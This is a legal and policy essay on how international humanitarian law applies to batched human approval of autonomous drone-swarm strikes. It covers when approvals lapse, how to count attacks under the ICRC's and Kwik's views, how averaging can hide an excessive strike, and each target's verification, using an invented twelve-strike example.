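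Too many requests for approval may also make the approvals worthless. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation's view that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". An operator could do that on the twelfth separate request as easily as with one button for twelve strikes. Leaving drone 7 idle until the operator has finished the current batch avoids some interruptions, but the new target may be gone by then.

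The interface should show links between strikes before the operator decides. A line on the map could join strikes 10 and 11, and crossing out strike 10 could automatically put strike 11 on hold. This is in the spirit of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires interfaces to be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. Showing links would make the screen busier when the operator has only a minute to decide. The software can show only the links in its data. If it planned drone 11's route without data on the village, that link will not appear unless someone enters it by hand.

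### When an approval lapses

An approval should lapse when the plan changes in a way that affects the reasons for it. Engineers' existing rules for when a plan has failed serve a different purpose. In *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024), a central monitor tries to repair the plan when something goes wrong. The system needs a completely new plan only if new tasks arrive, a robot's failure makes the plan invalid, or the repair doesn't work.

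By that standard, a ten-minute delay to one drone may need only a repair. But if the delay moves the strike beside the occupied house to the time when children come home from school, the operator's reasons for approving it no longer apply, even though the drones can still carry out the plan. For strikes, a material change would include a different target or weapon, a route over people who were not under the old one, a delay beyond an agreed limit, new civilians nearby, or the failure of a strike that another depends on. Swapping two identical drones on the same route probably would not count.

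Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a harder example. A brigade launches a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

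A commander who approves a strike on a group of tanks approves them as a group in one place. If the tanks scatter, someone has to decide which vehicles belonged to the group and what is near each of them. One could argue that the approval still holds, since the commander approved the destruction of those tanks. A cautious design would let it lapse for every tank that the drones had not tracked continuously, and would require new approval for any tank that had moved close to civilians. The drawback is that the enemy could gain time by scattering.

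The Department of Defense directive, which the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to update, contains a general rule of this kind. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within time, area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The rule is only as precise as the intentions someone has written into the system. A swarm with a limit on area but none on civilian movement would not detect the problem with the school.

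A stricter option is to freeze the plan once the operator has approved it. *Multi-Robot Task Planning to Secure Human Group Progress* (2023), which grew out of a French Army robotics challenge, describes a system that sends the plan to the robots only after the operator validates it, and replans only when the operator asks. The plans also have to be simple enough for the operator to understand. Freezing the plan prevents unnoticed changes, but it also means the system won't adapt to a drone failure until the operator requests a new plan. The model also ignores communication problems, which a strike swarm would have to handle.

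### Losing the link after the approval

A partial veto may reach only some of the drones. Suppose the operator crosses out target 7, a lorry, after launch. Drone 7 receives the message and turns away, but drone 3 does not receive it. In a swarm whose drones take over one another's targets without outside command, as i-HLS describes, drone 3 may then destroy the lorry in drone 7's place, despite the veto.

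To prevent this, each drone could carry permission to strike only its own target, and take over another drone's target only after a new message from the operator. Drone 3 would then not strike the lorry even if it never received the veto. But the swarm could no longer make up for its losses while the enemy is jamming it, and that ability is one of the main reasons to build a swarm.

This doesn't help if drone 7 itself never receives the veto. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead, could pursue a selected target on their own after losing the data link. A commentary in War on the Rocks defends relying on the earlier decision. It argues that people exercise judgement when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon, and that the phrase "in the loop" implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional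 weapons do not have.

Like an artillery shell, a drone without a link cannot be recalled. But a shell lands within a minute or so, while a drone may still be flying half an hour after the approval. The longer it flies without a link, the more the approval depends on nothing having changed.

An expiry time would limit this risk. If the drone has not struck by then and can't reach the operator, it abandons the attack. As a rough guide, if a sound strike is worth 1 and a wrongful one −20, as before, continuing without a link makes sense only while the chance that the strike is wrong stays below about 5 per cent. Suppose target 6, a vehicle, had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong when approved, and that this rises by one percentage point a minute as the vehicle moves and people come and go. Its approval should lapse in just under three minutes. A warehouse that analysts have watched for weeks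 might keep its approval for hours, so a single expiry time for the whole batch would be too long for the vehicles or too short for the warehouse.

Expiry times have a military drawback, because an enemy who learns that the drones abort their strikes when they lose contact has a reason to jam them. Without an expiry time, the strikes go ahead despite jamming, and the operator cannot cancel them.

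## Deciding whether a batch is one attack or several

In the invented case, one button press sends twelve drones against twelve targets. The duties of precaution apply to each attack, so someone has to determine how many attacks the batch contains.

Whether the twelve strikes are one attack or several changes what the commander must justify. If they are one attack, the commander can weigh all the expected civilian harm against all the expected military advantage, and the destruction of the eleven other targets may help to excuse the deaths in the house beside target 9. If they are twelve attacks, the commander can weigh only the advantage of destroying target 9 against those deaths. The count also affects how often the commander must judge proportionality. A three-hour swarm operation might need one judgement, at the start, if it is a single attack, but it needs eight if it is eight attacks.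 Verification depends less on the count, because the attacker must verify every object, even when several belong to the same attack.

### Where the treaty stops

Under Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against an enemy counts as an attack, even if the side that commits it is defending itself. The definition covers a missile fired in self-defence and excludes a scouting flight, but it does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. A machine-gun burst is an act of violence, but so is each bullet in it and, in ordinary speech, a week-long assault on a town.

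The number of button presses also doesn't determine whether a batch is one attack or several. If each press counted as one attack, an engineer could turn twelve attacks into one by redesigning the screen, even though the same drones would hit the same places. The number of presses does show how many times a person made a decision, which is useful for other purposes.

In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledges that views differ on how to count attacks when a weapon can strike several times. Each strike could be an attack, or everything the weapon does after activation could be a single attack. The ICRC holds that an attack occurs each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, whether with one strike or several at once. On this view, each attack begins when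 a person activates the weapon, after which it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so one press of a button can start twelve attacks at once.

The paper gives two reasons for saying that an attack starts at activation. Only people can make the legal assessments, and with a weapon of this kind they can make them only before activation. A treaty on landmines, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, already applies several rules from the moment someone lays the mine. Both reasons are good, but a government that prefers a broader count could accept them and still treat four tanks in a row as one attack rather than four.

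The ICRC also limits its answer to weapons that select their own targets by matching sensor data to a general profile, such as the shape of a type of military vehicle. It excludes weapons that lock on to targets a person has already chosen. In a mixed batch, the answer covers the drone that will hit any launcher it finds in the valley, but not the drones assigned to five particular warehouses. A lawyer could extend it to the warehouses by analogy, since it would be odd if having a person choose the targets reduced the number of attacks.

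This definition is awkward to apply to exception mode. A swarm that picks its own targets needs no human intervention once someone switches that mode on. Taken literally, the definition means the attacks start then, before the software has drawn up a batch, and the commander would have to judge strikes that nobody has yet proposed. In consent mode, the attacks start when the operator approves the batch, and the operator at least has a list to look at.

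### From a single shot to a shared signature

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, thinks that vagueness about the size of an attack has held back the debate on autonomous weapons. People often agree that a commander must make legal judgements for each attack, then draw opposite conclusions because they mean different things by "attack". Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) arranges the possible meanings on a scale, which the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) summarises in four steps. The examples in the last column are invented.

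| Scope | What counts as one attack | Example with a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | Each individual shot | One warhead |
| Single | All shots at the same target | Two drones that hit the same launcher |
| Group | A burst of shots at a small group of targets | Four launchers in one field, hit within seconds |
| Signature | All shots at targets with a shared characteristic | Every launcher the swarm finds in the valley that afternoon |

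Kwik rejects both extremes. If every shot is an attack, and the commander must make a legal judgement before each attack, no weapon may fire a second shot without a person's judgement, which would rule out autonomous weapons entirely. Opponents of these weapons might welcome that result, but the same reading fits ordinary warfare badly. A gunner who fires a burst at a tank doesn't weigh civilian harm against military advantage between rounds, and few people, if any, think the law requires it.

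At the other extreme, the broadest reading treats everything that follows one activation as a single attack. A commander could then make one judgement at noon and let the weapon strike targets until dusk, however much conditions changed. Kwik argues that both extremes conflict with the principles and practice of targeting, because the law is meant to balance military needs against the protection of civilians and each extreme sacrifices one of the two.

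He proposes a middle course in which engagements close together in both time and space may form one attack, and all others are separate attacks. The method sets a maximum on how much autonomous activity commanders may lawfully group together, and a careful commander may still judge each target separately.

The summary illustrates the method with an officer called Commander-A. At noon, Commander-A activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock, the same weapon fires six shots at four tanks guarding the main routes into a city. Counting shots gives thirteen attacks, and counting targets gives eight. Counting activations would give two, while Kwik's method gives five.

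The Asser Institute doesn't explain how it counts five attacks, and says only that the number matches none of the four scopes. The division that best fits the test is one attack on the platoon, whose tanks were presumably together, and one on each of the four tanks guarding different routes. This division would also explain why the total matches none of the scopes, because it uses a different scope for each part of the day. It groups four tanks at noon and treats each tank separately at three o'clock, although the weapon, the commander and the type of target are the same.

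Closeness is a sensible test because the closer together the strikes are, the more of them one judgement can cover. Someone looking at four tanks in a field sees the same hedges, farmhouse and people around all of them, and what they learn will probably still be true ten seconds later. But they can't tell who is standing beside a tank on the southern road by looking at one on the northern road.

### Twelve strikes, bunched and scattered

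Suppose twelve targets stand in one yard 200 metres across, and all the drones arrive within 20 seconds. By Kwik's test, this looks like one attack. If the same targets are several kilometres apart along the valley, this is probably twelve attacks, even if every drone hits in the same second. Most real batches would fall between these two cases.

| Arrangement of the twelve targets | Likely count by closeness | Count by target |
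|---|---|---|
| All in one yard, hit within 20 seconds | 1 | 12 |
| All in one yard, six hit at once and six half an hour later | 2 | 12 |
| Five warehouses in one depot, seven vehicles kilometres apart | 8 | 12 |
| All kilometres apart, hit in the same second | 12 | 12 |

Under the third arrangement, the operator would have to make eight proportionality judgements. The 45 usable seconds calculated earlier would allow between five and six seconds for each, so most would have to be made before the batch reached the screen.

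The table does not show that Kwik's test depends on context and has no fixed distances. One lawyer might count twelve launchers parked 400 metres apart along a road as one attack, another as three and a third as twelve. A force that wants consistent answers would have to write its own rule, for example that one judgement may cover two strikes only if the same civilians could be near both targets. That rule would permit longer distances in a desert than in a town, which is probably right.

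A swarm also weakens the timing half of the test. With a single tank or aircraft, strikes that are close in time are usually close in space too, because the weapon has to travel between them. A swarm can hit twelve places across a district at once. Simultaneous strikes then show only that the software has synchronised the drones, so the test has to rely mostly on distance.

The number of attacks can change while the drones are in flight. When the commander approved the strikes on the tank formation mentioned earlier, the tanks stood together, so striking them counted as one attack. The tanks then scattered, and by the time the drones reach them they may be in six different places, each with different surroundings. If they were grouped because one look could cover them all, that reason no longer holds, and the single judgement should no longer apply.

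### Separate objectives in a town

One provision of the Protocol, Article 51(5)(a), addresses grouping. In a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians, an attacker may not bombard several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as if they were one. The Protocol classes such bombardment as indiscriminate, meaning that it strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. The provision was a response to the area bombing of the Second World War, in which air forces bombed whole districts, including homes, because they contained several factories.

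Paragraph 5(a) prohibits treating separate objectives as one. An attack may have more than one objective, so the provision does not by itself forbid one approval for twelve targets in a town. If an attacker sends four drones at four launchers in four streets, each aimed at its own launcher, that may be one attack or four, but either way the attacker has not treated the launchers as one objective. A developer who shows that a batch is a single attack therefore has not yet shown that it satisfies paragraph 5(a).

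How far the provision applies to precise weapons depends on what it means to "treat" several objectives as one. If the word refers to where the explosives land, the provision mostly doesn't cover accurate drones. Suppose the four launchers stand at the corners of a square with sides of 300 metres. A salvo of unguided rockets spread over the square would hit nine hectares of homes, which is what the drafters wanted to prevent. Four accurate drones would hit only the corners and not the homes between them, even though the operator approved all four strikes with one button press.

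The provision applies to bombardment "by any methods or means", so the use of drones is no defence in itself. Reading "treat" to include how the attacker thinks about the targets would be a stretch, because the provision describes a kind of bombardment, not a state of mind, and the duties of precaution already cover careless approval of accurate strikes. The argument for this broader reading is that an operator who never considers the four streets separately has treated them as one place, however the drones carry out the strikes. The reading also fits the purpose of protecting people who live near each objective.

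Precision may still make the provision more demanding. During the treaty negotiations, the American delegation took "clearly separated" to require a significant distance, at least enough for an attacker to strike the objectives individually. A bomber crew in 1943 could not reliably hit one of two factories 300 metres apart without hitting the other, but a small drone can. On that reading, better weapons increase the number of objectives an attacker must treat as distinct, and a force with accurate drones has less justification for covering a square with rockets.

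The hardest case is a batch that approves a category of target within an area. The operator draws a box around the same nine hectares and tells four drones to hit any launcher inside. This resembles a precise attack because the drones will strike only where the software detects a match, but it also resembles area bombing because the operator has directed force at a district without knowing what is in it. A lawyer may not need paragraph 5(a) to decide this, since the ICRC reaches a clear answer through the general ban on indiscriminate attacks. It considers activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user does not know what else could trigger it. In a town with lorries carrying drainpipes, the operator would have to know how the classifier responds to drainpipes before drawing the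 box.

### Advantage from the attack as a whole

Whether a batch counts as one attack or several matters most for proportionality, because it determines which advantages an attacker may weigh against which deaths. The United Kingdom declared on ratifying the Protocol that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage expected from the attack considered "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The ICRC lists nine other states that take this position: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Spain. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its military's Law of War Manual states a similar view.

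These governments have a reasonable point, since some strikes make sense only as part of a larger operation. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied aircraft also bombed the area around Calais to mislead the Germans about where the invasion would come. Someone judging one of those raids alone would have missed much of its value.

Strikes 10 and 11 illustrate the same point with numbers. Suppose destroying an ordinary launcher is worth one unit of advantage, and a commander regards more than two expected civilian deaths per unit as excessive. The law sets no such exchange rate and commanders don't use one, but the figures make the reasoning easier to follow. Destroying the anti-aircraft gun that drone 10 attacks is worth one unit, and the strike works four times in five. A bus has stopped nearby, so the strike is expected to kill three civilians. Judged alone, it offers 0.8 expected units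 of advantage for three expected deaths, or 3.75 deaths per unit, which is excessive.

Now suppose target 11 is a command post worth five units, and drone 11 can reach and destroy it safely, but only after strike 10 has destroyed the gun. Strike 10 succeeds four times in five, and success now makes a total of six units possible, which averages 4.8 units. The three deaths come to about 0.6 per unit. A commander who ignored the link between the two strikes would have rejected strike 10, which this standard allows.

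The declarations don't define the attack whose whole advantage counts, so a government could treat an afternoon's fighting, or a campaign, as one attack. They also mention only advantage. If a commander counted the advantage of all twelve strikes but the harm of just one, nearly any strike would pass as proportionate. The commander must count advantage and harm across the same group of strikes. In the example, anyone who credits strike 10 with the value of the command post must also count any civilians drone 11 is expected to kill.

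The ICRC addresses the first problem with two conditions. First, an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, a point for which the ICRC cites a study group of the International Law Association. Second, whether strikes may be pooled depends on how they are related, for instance whether together they are meant to destroy a single, composite military objective. In the ICRC's example, an attacker launches loitering weapons against enemy radars during a complex air attack on an air-defence system, and may judge the advantage of each radar strike in light of the attack on the whole system. Without such a relationship, each strike has to be justified by its own advantage.

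Even for the radars, the attacker assesses each strike for proportionality. The wider attack affects how much each radar is worth, but the attacker must still consider the harm that particular strike will do. This is compatible with paragraph 5(a), since the attacker targets each radar separately and considers them together only to judge their value.

The ICRC's condition and Kwik's test can give different results. Radars 40 kilometres apart may belong to one air-defence system. A launcher and an unrelated fuel lorry may be parked side by side, and closeness would group them even though their military value is unconnected. Kwik's test is better for showing when one look can cover several places. The relationship between the strikes seems the better guide to which advantages may be added together, because parking a fuel lorry beside a launcher doesn't make destroying the lorry more useful.

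The military advantage of the twelve strikes can be pooled only if the strikes have a military connection. Approving them on the same screen, in the same minute and with one button does not create one. Strikes 10 and 11 have such a connection, but a strike on a warehouse at the other end of the valley, which the software added because a drone was free, does not.

### How an average hides one strike

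Target 9 is beside an occupied house. Suppose a strike on it is expected to kill six civilians, and the other eleven strikes are expected to kill none. Each of the twelve targets is worth one unit, and for now no strike is linked to another.

| | Expected deaths | Advantage | Deaths per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Strike 9 alone | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| The other eleven | 0 | 11 | 0 |

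At a limit of two deaths per unit, the batch passes easily, but strike 9 is at three times the limit. An interface that displayed "0.5 expected deaths per strike" would be accurate but would hide this. Displaying the total of six would be more useful, but the operator would still need to know that all six deaths were expected from strike 9.

Averaging also means that adding sound strikes to a batch can bring it within the limit despite a bad one. Strike 9 could be expected to kill 24 people in a batch of twelve, or 48 in a batch of twenty-four, and the average would still be within the limit. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software that searches for a plan with a good overall score will keep a bad strike if the other strikes are good enough, unless an engineer has programmed it to check each one.

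A planner can avoid the problem by removing one strike at a time and seeing what changes. Without strike 9, the force loses one unit of advantage and spares six lives, so the strike is excessive, which the average would hide. In the earlier example, removing strike 10 also makes strike 11 impossible. The force loses 4.8 units and spares three lives, so strike 10 is acceptable, although a reviewer who looked at it in isolation would wrongly reject it.

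Even if the batch is one attack, and six expected deaths in total are not excessive for twelve units, the commander must still take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. Dropping strike 9 would remove all the expected deaths and give up one-twelfth of the advantage, and a smaller warhead might give up less. The attack may therefore be proportionate and still breach the duty to take precautions. A force that chose to fit a single button will also find it hard to argue that nobody could remove one strike.

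A second kind of averaging arises when the operator approves a category of target. Suppose the last drone will hit any launcher it finds in the valley. There is an 80 per cent chance that the launcher will be in an open field with no civilians nearby, and a 20 per cent chance that it will be beside a house, where the strike would kill six people. The expected number of deaths is 1.2, which is within the limit of two for a target worth one unit. The ICRC does not accept this reasoning. It says that when users don't know which object will trigger a strike, or where, they must ensure that every possible strike would be proportionate, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

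That is a strict standard, and critics could fairly object that every attack involves uncertainty. An artillery officer can't rule out someone walking into the field while the shell is in the air. But a swarm operator often has a remedy that the artillery officer lacks. If the map shows the houses, the operator can cut them out of the search area before launch, and the drone then won't strike any launcher it finds there. The remaining risk is to houses and people that the map doesn't show, and it grows with the size of the area and the length of the search. The ICRC therefore argues for limits on both, and on the number of strikes in a single operation.

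### Harm that no single strike explains

Reviewing each strike separately is not always safer for civilians, because it can also miss harm. The Asser Institute does broadly link humanitarian interests with a narrow definition of an attack, and military efficiency with a broad one.

Reviewing strikes separately goes wrong when the harm grows faster than the number of strikes, or the advantage grows more slowly. Strikes that each stay within the limit can then exceed it together. This can't happen when harm and advantage simply add up. If twelve strikes each carry one expected death and one unit of advantage, the total is twelve deaths for twelve units, the same rate as for a single strike.

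Harm can grow faster than the number of strikes when several fall on one neighbourhood. Suppose four of the twelve targets are on the edge of the same district. Each strike alone would be expected to kill one civilian and injure several more, whom the local clinic could treat. If all four land within a minute, the clinic can't treat everyone, and the expected deaths rise from four to eleven. The four targets are worth four units, so the limit is eight deaths, and the four strikes together exceed it even though each would pass on its own.

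The clinic's patients count legally as well as morally. According to the ICRC, attackers must consider any indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, however distant or delayed, as long as the attack causes it. If the strikes happened on different days, an attentive commander would probably notice the problem, because by the fourth day everyone would know the clinic was full. In a batch, all four strikes go ahead together, so the commander loses that chance, and each reviewer can truthfully say that the clinic had free beds at the time of approval.

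Kwik's grouping helps civilians here. The four strikes are close in time and space, so his test would make them one attack, and the commander would have to consider the overloaded clinic. The test would not help with two bridges five kilometres apart that carry the only roads to a hospital. Destroying either bridge alone leaves the other road open, so the expected deaths from each strike are zero, but destroying both might cause ten. The distance suggests two attacks, and a reviewer who assesses each strike separately would find nothing wrong with either. Comparing the full plan with one that omits a strike would reveal the problem, since sparing either bridge prevents all ten deaths.

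Military advantage grows more slowly when targets duplicate one another. If a fuel depot needs three of its four pumps to supply an armoured brigade, destroying two stops the supply. Striking the other two adds little unless one of the first two strikes fails. A planner who gives every pump the same value will overestimate the batch's advantage, and may accept deaths at the fourth pump for almost no added advantage.

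A force can avoid much of the dispute about how to count attacks by assessing the strikes both individually and together. A reviewer examines the harm and advantage each strike adds to the plan, then the combined harm to each neighbourhood and to services that several strikes might affect, such as the clinic or the hospital road. If every strike and every combination is acceptable, counting the batch as one attack or twelve makes little difference to proportionality. If strike 9 is acceptable only when its harm is weighed against the advantage from unrelated targets, the force is treating the whole batch as one attack, which the ICRC's conditions would not allow.

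None of this can be done in 60 seconds. Twelve strikes form 66 pairs, and a planner has to consider four strikes together to see that the clinic would be overloaded. Software can search the combinations and estimate the deaths if someone has entered the clinic, the bridges and the hospital in its data. A person has to judge whether eleven deaths are excessive, and needs to see a map of the district while there is still time to move one of the strikes to another hour.

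## Verifying each target and keeping the power to cancel

One approval can be the last human act before twelve strikes, but it can't replace checking each of the twelve targets. The duty of verification concerns what people do to find out whether each target is military, and approving the strikes doesn't establish that. Lawyers disagree about when the checking must be complete and whether a machine may do some of it.

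### A duty owed for each object

The duty of verification in Article 57(2)(a)(i) applies to "the objectives to be attacked" and includes checking that no other rule of the Protocol protects them. Sari argues that the quoted phrase refers to the particular people or things the weapons will hit, not to the class they belong to. Sari's example fits target 7. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that doesn't establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry.

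The drafting history supports this reading. A 1958 draft already required attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified", and a 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol called for identification "in a given case". Military manuals also support it. According to Sari, the American manual requires attackers to confirm that the person or object is the intended target, and the Danish manual extends verification to anything that could help clarify the nature of the individual object.

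Sari also relies on judgments of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, was tried over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The judges did not accept the mere assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls as a defence. They asked whether any credible intelligence had supported treating the specific target as military, and found none. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges rejected this in 2009 and held that civilian and military must be distinguished case by case.

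The second case is relevant to a commander who approves strikes on "the launchers in the valley", because a valley known to contain launchers is also a zone with a military character. But both judgments came from criminal trials about attacks on civilians, and neither concerned targeting software, so they have limited authority here. They show that a general description of a place can't justify a particular strike, but they don't settle how closely anyone must examine each object, or whether a machine may do the examining.

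Not everyone reads the word "specific" as Sari does. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a dispute over the related ban on indiscriminate attacks, which requires an attacker to aim at a "specific military objective". Some argue that a class of targets can meet this description, while others insist on one particular target when the weapon is autonomous. The broader reading would let an attacker aim at a class of military targets, but a civilian lorry would still fall outside that class.

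### How sure somebody has to be

Attackers have a duty to try to verify their targets, but they do not have to be right. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected wording under which attackers "shall ensure" that targets are military, because they considered it unrealistic. An attacker who checks properly and still hits a lorry has therefore not necessarily broken this rule. An operator who approves twelve strikes without any check has not complied, even if all twelve targets turn out to be launchers.

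Governments differ on how much doubt an attacker may have left after checking. Sari collects their standards:

- A Red Cross commentary of 1987 tells attackers to seek more information "even if there is only slight doubt", which many lawyers consider unrealistic.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful.
- The United Kingdom gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial.
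- The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which excludes "mere speculation".

Whichever standard applies, each target must meet it individually. Suppose a developer reports that the targets in a batch have an average probability of 95 per cent of being launchers. Each target could have a probability of 95 per cent, or eleven could be certain and target 7 could have a probability of only 40 per cent. In the second case, target 7 fails even Norway's test, however good the evidence about the other eleven is.

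Sari thinks the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would cause, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. That seems right, and it makes batching harder. An operator might reasonably accept more doubt about a launcher that is about to fire on a town than about a parked lorry that will still be there tomorrow. If the software applies one confidence setting to all twelve targets, the setting will be too strict for some or too loose for others.

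### Why a place on the list is not enough

Some of the targets may come from a list that a commander approved after NATO's full targeting procedure. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that the attacker must still verify a person or object on an approved list. The attacker needs sufficiently current intelligence and must keep reassessing the target until the attack. Under the British manual, staff must constantly review target lists as new information arrives. Its example is an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere.

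Sari explains that the list isn't enough because the people who validate a target at headquarters examine a file, which describes the object as someone saw it days or weeks ago, while the weapon hits the object as it is now. Somebody or something has to match the object to the file, and NATO's procedure does this at positive identification, just before the strike. For the same reason, Norway requires an attacker who loses sight of a person to identify them again.

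For the five warehouses in a mixed batch, a one-second glance by the operator can be enough only if it shows something current. A drone's picture from this afternoon could show that the gates are open and the building is empty, while a red diamond on a map shows only that the warehouse was on this morning's list.

The operator need not do all this personally. The United States has argued that different people in a chain of command can carry out different precautions, as Bruun and colleagues report. But the operator shares responsibility with the people who drew up the list. Most states have come to take a wider view than Switzerland and Austria, which once argued that the duties could realistically bind only senior commanders. Under the British manual, responsibility depends on whether a person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out, and it can extend down to a single soldier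 who opens fire on their own initiative. A swarm operator who can veto a batch has some discretion, even if the only choice is between all the strikes and none.

### Four parts, applied to the lorry

The Protocol does not list the steps of verification, but Sari derives four from its wording and from military practice. The attacker gathers information about the target, assesses how reliable the information is, and decides whether the target is legally a military objective. Finally, the attacker confirms that the object about to be hit is the one that the information and the legal decision are about, a step Sari calls individuation.

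For target 7, the civilian lorry labelled as a launcher, a group decision can cover some of this work but not all of it.

| Part of the duty | What one decision can cover for the whole batch | What target 7 needs for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sending a drone to photograph the valley | A usable picture of this vehicle |
| Assessing reliability | Checking the camera, the weather and the classifier's test results | Asking whether this picture supports the label |
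| Legal characterisation | Deciding that enemy rocket launchers are military objectives | Applying that decision only if this is an enemy launcher |
| Individuation | Setting the rules for the final check | Confirming, just before the strike, what drone 7 is about to hit |

The work on the left-hand side of the table is substantial, but it only needs to be done once for all twelve targets. A lawyer doesn't need to decide again for each launcher that launchers are military. If an analyst finds that fog has degraded every picture, that finding applies to all twelve targets.

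A single legal decision is harder to apply across a batch when the targets are military only because of how the enemy uses them. A warehouse is a military objective if it holds missiles, but the next warehouse may hold flour, so somebody has to make a separate legal decision for each warehouse in a batch. The same goes for ordinary lorries that an army has requisitioned, since they may later return to civilian use.

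In the invented case, the shared legal decision was correct, because launchers are military. The mistake was in assessing reliability, because nobody asked whether the picture of this vehicle supported the label. Individuation might not catch this mistake. If the final check only confirms that drone 7 has found the vehicle in the approved picture, the drone would pass, because it has found the same lorry in the same place, carrying the same pipes. It would then destroy a lorry that had been mislabelled as a launcher.

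Merel Ekelhof, a researcher whom Sari cites, points out that in existing operations a single intelligence source may be enough for a formal positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target. The final check on a batch should therefore confirm that each object is the one the operator approved and that the evidence still shows it to be military.

### What a drone can confirm by itself

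How far a machine can verify a target depends partly on what it looks for. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy flies to an area chosen in advance, circles, and searches for radar emissions. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on one that matches. People decide beforehand that such radars are military and how close a match must be. The weapon gathers some of the information, assesses the match and picks out the individual radar. This delegates only a modest amount to the weapon, because the hostile signal it detects also defines the target category.

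The second weapon, the SPICE-250, is a guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images by features it has learned. According to its manufacturer, a pilot normally assigns a target to each weapon. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for several types of vehicle, ranks what it finds, selects one target and tracks it until impact. Such a weapon would use visual features as a proxy for the legally relevant facts, so its check would be only as reliable as the link between the two.

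A launcher-hunting swarm is closer to the second weapon. Long tubes on a lorry suggest a launcher, but they could also be drainpipes. The Harpy doesn't prove that a swarm can verify launchers, because its own task is much easier. One remedy is to use several types of information, preferably independent of one another, as the Danish manual asks. If a lorry looks like a launcher and another sensor has seen it fire, it is far less likely to be carrying drainpipes.

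### Who may make the judgement

The ICRC holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but people themselves must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Before activating an autonomous weapon, people must therefore judge every strike it could make.

For a list of twelve vehicles, the ban on delegation would let a classifier propose the label "launcher", but a person would have to decide whether target 7 is a military objective. An analyst could have decided this an hour earlier. If the software found the vehicle five minutes ago and nobody else has looked at it, the operator must decide, with less than four seconds on average to do so. If the operator approves a category instead of individual targets, someone must be satisfied before launch that anything that triggers a strike in the valley will be a military objective at that moment.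 The ICRC wants a treaty to limit such weapons to objects that are military by nature, partly because the status of those objects rarely changes between activation and strike.

Sari thinks this position fails on its own terms. A sensor that compares an object with a stored profile and applies a required level of confidence is already doing part of what the duty of verification demands, so it is hard to separate technical tasks from legal judgement. The objection about timing is stronger. If a weapon finds its own target, there is no particular object to verify at launch, and verification can't be complete until the weapon has found one. If only people may verify, and only before launch, no one could use an autonomous weapon lawfully. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't, since it proposes to ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

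This is a good objection, but it is stronger in some places than in others. Suppose a naval commander knows that every vessel in a patch of sea is an enemy warship. The commander has not seen the particular ship that a drone will hit, but knows it will be military. A defender of the ICRC could say that this is what verification before launch means, and that it explains the demand for small areas and short missions. This defence fails in a valley with farm traffic, where nobody can know in advance that every vehicle that may drive in will be military.

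The two sides are also closer on timing than Sari's account suggests. Sari reads the ICRC as requiring attackers to finish verification before launch, and quotes its demand for information "up to the launch of the attack". But in the same sentence, the ICRC also asks attackers to keep collecting and analysing information during the attack as far as feasible. It adds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

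On Sari's view, a batched approval does not complete the duty to verify targets that the weapons have still to find or confirm, and a person or machine must complete it for each one. Article 57 does not reserve that work for people. The Protocol presumes that people, and objects normally used by civilians, are civilian in case of doubt, and a drone that holds fire when its confidence is too low applies that presumption. But if people can feasibly check targets more reliably than the drones, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to do so, other things being equal. If a swarm sends back a clear picture of each target a minute before impact, someone would usually need to look at the pictures. If the delay would forfeit nearly all the military advantage, the drones may check alone, provided they can verify targets to the required standard.

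Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes further. He argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that the standard should be the "best application possible" of the law, not the best that humans can manage. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, similarly called human control a useful means of protecting civilians but not an end in itself.

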